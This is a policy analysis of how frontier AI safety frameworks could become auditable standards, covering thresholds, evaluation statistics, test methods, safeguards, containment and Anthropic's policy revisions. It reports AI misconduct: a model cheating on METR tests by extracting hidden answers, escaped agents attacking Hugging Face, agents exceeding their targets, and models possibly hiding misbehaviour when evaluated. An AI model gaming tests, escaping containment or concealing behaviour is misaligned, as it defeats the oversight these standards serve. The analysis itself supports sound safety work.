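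Careful editing can remove some ambiguity. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, which need not have the same effect. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The current policy adds an example. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. A reader who doubled the ninefold increase would get 18-fold instead.

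### One threshold as a "shall" clause

OpenAI's High cyber threshold is a good candidate for rewriting, because an observer can usually see whether an attack succeeded. A verifiable version needs to settle who uses the model, what they try to do, what the result is compared with, which number counts and what follows from it. One possible clause, with illustrative figures, is:

> Before first releasing a model outside the company, the developer shall test it on the network attacks in Annex A. In each attempt, a person without security training shall give the model a written goal and no further help. The tools in Annex B, as they stood on 1 January 2026, complete the attacks in Annex A in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. The developer shall fix the number of attempts in advance. The developer shall treat the model as having reached the threshold unless the results show, with 95 per cent confidence,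 that it completes fewer than 10 per cent of attempts.

The population is people without security training, and the task is a listed attack. Thephrase "reasonably hardened" is no longer needed, because the committee decides how well defended the networks are when it builds the annex. The baseline is a dated set of tools that almost always fail at the same attacks. The statistic is the share of attempts the model completes, and the last sentence gives the decision rule. Test set-up and scoring would need separate clauses.

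The rewritten clause covers less than OpenAI's original. It would miss a model that makes skilled attackers much faster but cannot finish an attack alone, which is the concern raised in the forum post. A committee could cover that case with a separate clause, but would then have to test people as well as models.

The 10 per cent limit also needs a justification, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 1 per cent per attempt, a hundred attempts give almost the same chance. A committee worried about patient attackers would want a much lower limit, which requires far more testing.

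### How many runs the clause needs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has them attempt a simulated attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack three times in one set of ten attempts and six times in another.

With so few attempts, both results are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result, is about 7 to 65 per cent for three completions and 26 to 88 per cent for six. These intervals overlap heavily, even though the second result is double the first. If the true rate were 45 per cent in both sets, a gap at least this large would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons.

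Under the sample clause, both results would put the model over the threshold, since neither comes close to showing a rate below 10 per cent. If the clause instead applied only when the results showed, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above 10 per cent, six completions would trigger safeguards. Three would not, because a model with a true rate of exactly 10 per cent would complete three or more of ten attempts about 7 per cent of the time.

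OpenAI's finding on Astra changed from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September. These findings reflect different standards of proof, and a consensus standard has to specify which one triggers the safeguards. For severe risks, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer and let "cannot rule out" trigger them, because the developer can run more tests if it thinks the result is wrong.

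A clean result can also be misleading. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 26 per cent, ten failures in a row happen about 5 per cent of the time. Zero successes in ten runs therefore still allow a true rate near 26 per cent, and the model would remain over the threshold. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the limit falls:

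| Limit on the true success rate | Runs needed if none succeeds | Runs needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A developer could probably manage 29 runs of a long attack before each major release. Running 299 would be much more expensive, and a single success would require another 174. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because if it could stop whenever the running total looked good, it would pass more often than it should.

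More testing can also protect a developer from a false alarm. Suppose a model's true success rate is 2 per cent, well under the limit. In 29 runs, it would have about a 44 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which would put it over the threshold. In 100 runs, the developer could have up to four successes and still show a rate below 10 per cent, so the model would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

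However, these calculations cover only the networks in the annex. Three hundred runs against one simulated company give a precise estimate for that company but little information about a bank with different defences. A committee would do better to spread the runs across many networks, although the results would then be harder to analyse because some networks are easier to attack than others.

### When the test subjects are people

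CB-1 concerns how much a model helps people, so the most direct test is a randomised trial in which one group works with the model and a similar group works without it. Active Site, a research organisation, ran such a trial in 2025 with 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In the group with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group with only the internet.

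The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. These results don't rule out that the models helped. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need about 435 people in each group. This assumes the usual settings of a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. The standard formula is

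*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.05, *p*₂ is 0.10 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives 435 after rounding up. With about 77 people in each group, a trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the doubling. It could reliably detect only something like a fourfold rise, from 5 to 20 per cent.

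A CB-1 clause built like the cyber one would therefore require about 870 volunteers, laboratory space and several months for each model it covered. The developer would probably have released a newer model by the time the results arrived. An easier task would need fewer people, since more of them would complete it, but it would be less like making a weapon.

Anthropic acts before it has proof of this kind. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its documents, reports that the company judged its Claude Mythos Preview model to have "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. Such a judgment is a reasonable basis for applying safeguards early, but a standard that used it would have to specify how likely the crossing must be, or require the safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule it out.

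A trial for CB-2 is not realistic. It would have to compare teams given the model against teams given one of the world's leading specialists, and on the scale just described it might need most of those specialists. The teams would also be trying to design a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

Pistillo proposes a way to avoid such experiments. Standards bodies would list the "precursory capabilities" of each dangerous capability, which are the smaller skills a model would need for it. Developers could start to agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum, and a body such as ISO or NIST would then complete it. An auditor could test each skill without anyone building a weapon. If a model clearly lacked a necessary skill, the auditor could rule out the dangerous capability.

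Lacking a precursor skill rules out a dangerous capability only if the skill is necessary for it. A user might supply the skill, or a different method might avoid the need for it. Once a model has every skill on the list, the tests don't show whether it can combine them. Precursor tests are therefore more useful for clearing weaker models than for classifying the strongest ones, which are the main concern of a frontier standard.

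### Thresholds on risk

A committee could instead limit the risk itself, for example by requiring that a model's release add no more than a stated amount to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. This is closer to what the public cares about. A capability threshold does not capture that a capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. Stelling and colleagues add that when a company states the risk it will accept, outsiders can see whether it later accepts more risk.

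Companies have already defined severe harm in numbers. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's cutoff is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Model Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. A committee could choose among these definitions fairly quickly.

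Probability is much harder to check. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk by multiplying three numbers: how many groups will try to use its model for an attack, what share will get past the safeguards, and how often the model's help will lead to a disaster. Experts might put the first between 1 and 10, the second between 1 and 10 per cent, and the third between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The estimate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 1,000 falls within that range, so a developer could pass or fail depending on which experts it asked. An auditor could check the multiplication and whether the experts were independent, but could not verify the estimate itself.

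Risk estimates are probably better for setting a threshold than for auditing one. The committee could use them to decide whether the cyber limit should be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The auditor would then check only the completion rate. If the estimates changed, the committee could revise the limit. The European Union's Code of Practice already asks developers to define tiers of systemic risk.

### Compute thresholds

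The easiest threshold to check is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (roughly a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The developer can calculate this estimate before training starts, and an auditor can compare it with the computing cluster's records.

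Training computation is only an indirect measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses in its example of normal progress, a developer could match that model two years later with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both limits. Giving a model more computing time during use can also make it more capable, but a limit on training computation does not count that time.

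A compute threshold is still useful for deciding who has to run the expensive tests. Anthropic wants third parties to determine which developers must provide a risk analysis, and to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. A compute threshold would let them sort most developers with little effort. The committee would need to lower the threshold over time and add another criterion to cover small models that perform unusually well.

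### Thresholds that developers set and justify

A standard could instead let each developer set its own level and justify it before testing. The best argument for this is that nobody yet knows the right wording. Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A committee that fixed the wording now might lock in a poor test, whereas developers could try several and learn from the results.

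But a developer could choose a level that its models are unlikely to reach and write a plausible justification for it. Customers also couldn't compare companies. A model at OpenAI's High level might have quite different abilities from one at a rival's similarly named level, yet both developers could hold the same certificate.

Changes to thresholds would need close attention. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, records that the May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy replaced a threshold about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new threshold is met only if a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic presents this as a clarification, but in its own change log Anthropic describes it as a revision to track the threat more closely. The new wording is more specific,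 but it may also be harder to meet, since a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist.

Outsiders can debate this change only because Anthropic published a marked-up copy of it. A standard could require every developer to publish one and to re-assess recent models under both the old and the new wording. An auditor could easily check that the developer had done this. If a model passed only under the new wording, it would be hard to call the change a clarification.

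### Safety cases

A safety case replaces the single threshold with an argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Stelling and colleagues describe three common forms of this argument. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. British regulators have required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following the Piper Alpha explosion.

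Developers are moving toward safety cases. Anthropic now bases its recommendations for the industry on "arguments making a strong case for safety" instead of fixed safety levels, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. Pistillo wants developers to commit to writing them at set points in development and to update their frameworks when a case exposes a weakness. The main advantage of a safety case is that it can combine evidence that no single test covers, such as a completion rate, the strength of the monitoring and the number of people with access. Writing one also requires the developer to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge.

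A safety case's reliability depends on the people who review it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Frontier AI has fewer experienced reviewers than aviation, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Its policy also warns that future AI systems may do much of the research behind a safety case and may be able to manipulate the evidence, a problem that aviation did not have.

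The requirement "The developer shall show that the model is safe enough" would fail the ISO drafting rule for the same reason as "sufficiently strong". A committee could instead require a safety case that lists its claims, evidence and assumptions, and require an independent reviewer to publish an opinion. That opinion would be useful to customers and regulators, but it would not verify that the model is safe enough.

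### What an auditor could certify today

The answers in the table are inferences from the evidence above, made on the assumption that the auditor has full access to the developer's records and can repeat tests.

| Claim | Could an auditor certify it? |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model with more than a stated number of operations | Yes, from cluster records |
| The developer wrote down its threshold, baseline and reasons before testing, and did not change them afterwards | Yes, from dated records |
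| The model completed three of ten attempts under recorded conditions | Yes |
| The model completes fewer than 10 per cent of attempts on the listed networks | Yes, with enough runs |
| The model cannot attack well-defended networks in general | No, because the list cannot represent them all |
| The model does not significantly help novices make a known biological weapon | Not with trials of the current size |
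| The model cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist | Only if it clearly lacks a necessary skill |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below a stated figure | No |
| The safety case contains the required parts, and its evidence exists | Yes |
| The safety case reaches the right conclusion | No, though an expert can give an opinion |

A committee could therefore start with a measured threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and require developers to set and justify their own thresholds for biological weapons. The certificate should list the two kinds of finding separately, because a customer could otherwise easily mistake a certified procedure for proof that a model is safe.

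## Writing requirements for evaluations and safeguards

The sample clause on cyberattacks left the test's set-up and scoring to separate clauses. Those clauses would form a test method, which lets two laboratories test the same thing and get comparable results. A test method for steel, for example, fixes the shape of the sample and how fast the machine pulls it, because both affect the force at which the steel breaks. The results of AI model evaluations are at least as sensitive to test conditions.

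### How the conditions change the score

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

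| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. But suppose a standard required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 60 hours. Under METR's usual method, the model would be clearly below that limit, since even the top of the interval is 40 hours. If cheating counted as success, the model would be far above the limit based on the same runs.

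How to score an attempt in which a model steals the answer depends on what the test is for. In a test of ordinary programming, stealing the answer does not show that the model can program. In a test of hacking, it may take much the same skill as the task itself, so marking it as a failure could make a dangerous model look safe. A standard should specify how each test scores these attempts and require developers to report how many there were. Where the scoring choice could move a model across a threshold, developers should report the result both ways.

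The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with two harnesses. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

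| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, soon mixed the two up by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the harness's effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July.

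A safety test could go wrong in the same way, although ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities. A capable attacker would use the better harness, so a developer should use the strongest one it knows of when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. A common harness is better for comparing companies. A minimum budget would be a poor way to define adequate elicitation. Astra's 62.7 per cent result cost about $26,000 and its 99.9 per cent result about $19,000, so a developer could meet a $25,000 minimum with the weaker result and miss it with the stronger one.

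### What a test method has to fix

| Item | What the standard should settle |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the service that ran it, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Tools | The harness, other software and internet access |
| Elicitation effort | The reasoning setting, and how testers may improve their prompts |
| Number of runs | The number of tasks and attempts, which the developer fixes in advance |
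| Scoring | The grader, the treatment of cheating, and how several attempts at one task count |
| Who runs it | The developer or an outsider, the tester's access, and the developer's control over the report |
| Report | All of the above, the uncertainty in the result, and logs that an auditor can inspect |

Several details that affect evaluation results are easy to overlook. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different services can run the same model with materially different capabilities. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that includes those of the United Kingdom and the United States. Scores also depend on how a standard counts repeated attempts. If a model solves every task once in ten attempts, it scores 10 per cent on average but 100 per cent if one success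 per task is enough. The average suits a test of reliability, while the higher figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

Elicitation needs a rule against tuning prompts on the tasks that produce the final score. The International Network calls such tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The institutes recommend splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. If the annex to the cyber clause contained 40 simulated networks, only 8 to 12 would be left for the reported result. The institutes describe the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a committee with so few tasks would probably want a smaller tuning set.

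Even CAISI, the government's testing centre, has had problems with internet access in its tests. According to NIST, CAISI had been running a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access, and CAISI noticed the difference only when it read the other testers' transcripts. It now runs coding tests offline, but lets models in cyber tests install software packages and use certain websites, because real attackers can do so.

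CAISI also found that some of its instructions were too strict. It had forbidden models to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although a human researcher would often download the source code. CAISI has rewritten these rules and uses several AI models to search transcripts for violations, and people check the models' findings. A standard could require all of this if it also required developers to show how often the automated reviewers agreed with people.

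METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why the report should identify who controlled the test. OpenAI gave METR useful access, including to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about the test. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A standard could require the report to disclose such terms, or forbid developers from blocking findings that reveal no confidential information.

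### What exists to build on

The nearest thing to an international test standard is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore put forward at SC 42's April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* explains that the document will set objectives for a good assessment but no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. The standard is limited to systems that take and produce text, and to attacks made through prompts. A frontier standard could use it to test whether a model refuses dangerous questions, but would need its own method for testing an agent that attacks a network.

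NIST's AI 800 series has more technical detail. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. AI 800-3 offers statistical models that can account for differences in task difficulty, and NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse, whose seven objectives would suit a frontier standard. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft on how much a model helps people, which is hard to measure with small trials.

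AISI, the British institute, has published an elicitation method that the three-way split draws on. It has also published evidence that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers give them larger computing budgets. In October it added technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, as Daws reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026).

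| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarks and red teaming | Technical Specification in preparation; ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025; apparently never finalised |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026; comments closed in March; apparently no final version |
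| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Published findings on current practice and its difficulties |
| NIST draft on uplift | How much a model helps people | Opened for comment on November 24, 2026 |
| AISI guidance | Elicitation, computing budgets, gaps in evaluation | Published, voluntary |
| International Network guidance | Automated tests of language models | Published July 2026, voluntary |

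Drafters could therefore take most clauses on running and reporting a benchmark from existing texts, changing "should" to "shall" where an auditor can check the result. The texts cover the tests that matter most for frontier models less thoroughly. The International Network's guidance excludes red teaming, agents and uplift studies, although it refers readers to other organisations' work on agents and uplift.

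### Tests too dangerous to publish

Anyone can obtain a published standard. If the answers to a biological test would help someone make a weapon, publishing the test with its answers would spread the knowledge that the safeguards protect. Publication also makes harmless tests less reliable, because developers may train models on the content, deliberately or not.

A committee can avoid part of the problem by testing something less hazardous. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 realistic chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 frontier models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Scale has kept the data private so that models cannot learn it. However, a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

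For more direct tests, the standard could have a closed annex. The public text would define the skill, the number and difficulty of the tasks, the scoring rules and how experts check the answers. A custodian, such as a safety institute, would hold the tasks and number each version so that an auditor could confirm which one the developer had used. The gene synthesis consortium's separate pathogen database works in a similar way. Not all committee members could see the annex before voting, but a few with security clearance, from different interest groups, could inspect it and report to the others.

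An accredited test house could then run the closed tests and give the developer only the results. In July, NIST (2026) launched a similar programme for less sensitive material, in which developers can volunteer models for testing in an isolated environment on data they have not seen. A laboratory that handled weapons-related tests would need much stronger security, since it would have both the hazardous questions and access to unreleased models.

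Secrecy makes errors harder to find. After people discovered that models could find answers in the project history of SWE-bench tasks, outsiders used public logs to work out how much this had affected the scores. Nobody outside the test house could do that with a closed annex. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, and the custodian of a hazardous test could publish its least dangerous tasks. The method itself has to stay public, because otherwise outsiders cannot judge what a pass means. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

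### Design, performance and process

A safeguard clause can require a particular control (design), a result (performance) or a series of steps (process). The clauses below and their figures are illustrative.

| | Design | Performance | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Two employees shall approve any copying of the weights | An outside team with an ordinary employee's access shall fail to copy the weights within four weeks | The developer shall reassess every six months who might steal the weights |
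| Misuse safeguards | A separate system shall screen every answer on listed subjects | In 500 hours, testers shall obtain full answers to no more than 1 of 50 listed requests | The developer shall retest the safeguards after every successful bypass |
| Containment during testing | The test environment shall allow connections only to listed addresses | Agents shall fail to reach any other address in a set number of trials | A person outside the evaluation team shall approve each high-risk run |

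The ISO/IEC Directives call for performance requirements where possible, because these leave companies free to find better designs. But a performance test isn't enough to show that model weights are secure, since a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare might steal them even if a hired team failed to in four weeks. Design requirements, such as rules on encryption and access, are easier to audit, but they are usually written to stop human thieves. A capable AI agent might also try to copy its own weights, so the requirements should cover access by AI systems as well as by staff.

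A design requirement for misuse safeguards would date quickly, as attackers find ways around particular filters and developers invent new filters. A performance figure means little unless the attackers' skill, time and access are known. A developer could block 99 per cent of well-known tricks and still fail against a new one. The standard therefore has to specify the skill, time and access testers will have, much as a test of a safe specifies the burglar's tools and time.

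The committee also has to settle which requests a model should refuse. Scale's researchers found that models often disagreed with experts about how serious a dual-use question was, and usually answered even when they recognised it as dual-use. A high refusal target would push developers to make models refuse legitimate chemists too. Until the committee has a reliable set of requests, the best clause would require developers to report both the harmful requests the model answered and the legitimate ones it refused, and would set no pass mark for either.

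### Containing a model during its own tests

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents renewed scrutiny of how developers test their models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Frameworks cover at length how to test models and protect the public after release, but none of the nine common elements that METR counted concerns the safety of the test environment. This omission is more serious because a model can be at its most dangerous during elicitation, when good practice may require testers to give it strong tools and switch off its safeguards.

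The ten practices that NIST and two other agencies issued in October go some way towards filling the gap. As described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise operators to:

- give an agent only the access that its task needs;
- route permitted connections through a monitored gateway;
- test the controls before relying on them;
- plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its limits;
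- plan to shut agents down if monitoring fails.

Some of this could become requirements with little change, since an auditor can look at a list of permitted connections or the record of a shutdown test. Other parts would have to change. Under the practices, a run should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but an auditor could check only that a leader had signed. A containment clause for a standard might read:

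> The developer shall run agents under evaluation in an environment that blocks every outgoing connection except those to addresses on a written list. Before the first run, and after each change to the environment, a person who did not build it shall try to reach unlisted addresses and record the results. If monitoring fails or an agent reaches an unlisted address, the developer shall stop all runs in that environment and shall not restart them until it has corrected the fault and repeated the test.

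This clause applies whatever caused the agent to stray. The agencies define a control incident more narrowly, as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes an agent following malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. The distinction may help investigators, but the affected company suffers the same damage in either case.

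Under this clause, an agent might still misuse a permitted connection, such as the one CAISI allows for installing software. Blocking that connection would be safer but would make a cyber test less realistic. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, which is a good reason to require decoys and automatic shutdown as well as a list of permitted connections.

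A developer should have to meet the containment clause even if its model never goes beyond its authorised target in a test, although developers might argue that better-behaved models need less containment. OpenAI built such a test after the Hugging Face incident, using difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's own test, and models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being evaluated. METR had warned in June that if later models showed far less bad behaviour, they might have learned to hide it.

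## Whether a standard would raise safety practice or fix it at a weak level

Once a committee has agreed on clauses for testing and containment, no single company can rewrite a clause it finds inconvenient, but a mistaken clause is also hard to remove. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is useful for examining both effects because the company explained in detail what it thought was wrong with the old text.

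### The case for codifying now

A standard is mainly a way to bring other developers up to the leaders' level. In a post urging AI safety researchers to take part in standards work, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argue that a standard restates loose practices precisely enough for a new company to adopt them cheaply. A standard also gives outsiders a minimum to judge every developer by, even if no law refers to it. Someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards replied to the post that standards rarely influence the leading companies. There would still be plenty to gain, since even the best framework scored far below SaferAI's "peer ceiling".

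A written requirement can also make a company do work it might otherwise neglect. Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this requirement, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, believes the company would not have achieved this without something like the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that the screening work spanned production systems, customer complaints, requests for exemptions and partners that offer the models on their own platforms. A public requirement gave everyone involved the same goal, although he is unsure the goal was worth all the effort.

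Under a standard, a company could not narrow a requirement shortly before having to meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the new security level it activated that month did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Karnofsky thinks that stopping technically skilled employees with access to the weights was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but a standards committee would have had to hear from people who disagreed before making the change.

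Waiting can also give a committee a weaker starting point. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights now appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, it was a commitment for more capable models. A committee that started from developers' current commitments would have to make a new case for including it.

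### The case for waiting

A committee that needs its members' agreement will probably settle near what they already do. Karnofsky has noticed that officials in policy discussions care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what developers already do. A minimum at that level could improve the weakest companies while requiring nothing new of the strongest. It could also discourage experiments, which is why Williams and Freund warn the industry against settling too early on one approach.

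A standard may also remain in force after the evidence behind it has changed. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Low scores on these tests once supported a claim that the risk was low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. An auditor who applied them today would learn little about whether a model was dangerous.

Finally, a company may focus on meeting the requirement instead of reducing the danger. Anthropic's security work focused heavily on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal the very large files that contain a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from many small, routine improvements. A standard could make this problem worse, because companies would earn certification for the listed control and not for the routine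 work.

A company can also file one safety framework and follow another. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks. Thezvi expects that any company could game a compulsory risk report. Having two documents can be sensible if the company's own policy is stricter than the one it files, but an auditor who checks only the filed document can't tell whether it is.

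### How Anthropic's pledge worked

Anthropic's original 2023 policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

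Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the pledge was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

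Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) starts with safeguards the company expects to manage alone and promises more in certain situations. The old policy started with demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It has not promised to delay in most other situations.

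Anthropic lost some trust over the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but they came to prefer an open change to falling behind competitors or keeping the pledge and then using the exception.

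### What a standard from 2024 would have preserved

The last column is an inference about what would have happened if a committee had turned Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies into a standard by the end of 2024.

| Text in the policy | What happened later | Effect of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 | The duty survives, but an auditor cannot verify "acceptable" risk |
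| Stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help | In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had set, did not require them | Developers pay for safeguards that may not be needed |
| A sixfold margin, measured in computing power, between the tests and the danger | Anthropic found that it could not predict the margin with confidence | Developers report a figure they cannot support |
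| Tests specified in advance | Anthropic replaced them with a general argument that a model was far from the threshold | Auditors apply outdated tests |
| A case that misalignment risks are under control, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 | The duty survives just as it may be about to apply |

The last row is the best argument for having had a standard, because a company should not have sole control over when its thresholds change. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, its new policy had only a higher threshold for AI research. The subject still had some coverage, since Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models.

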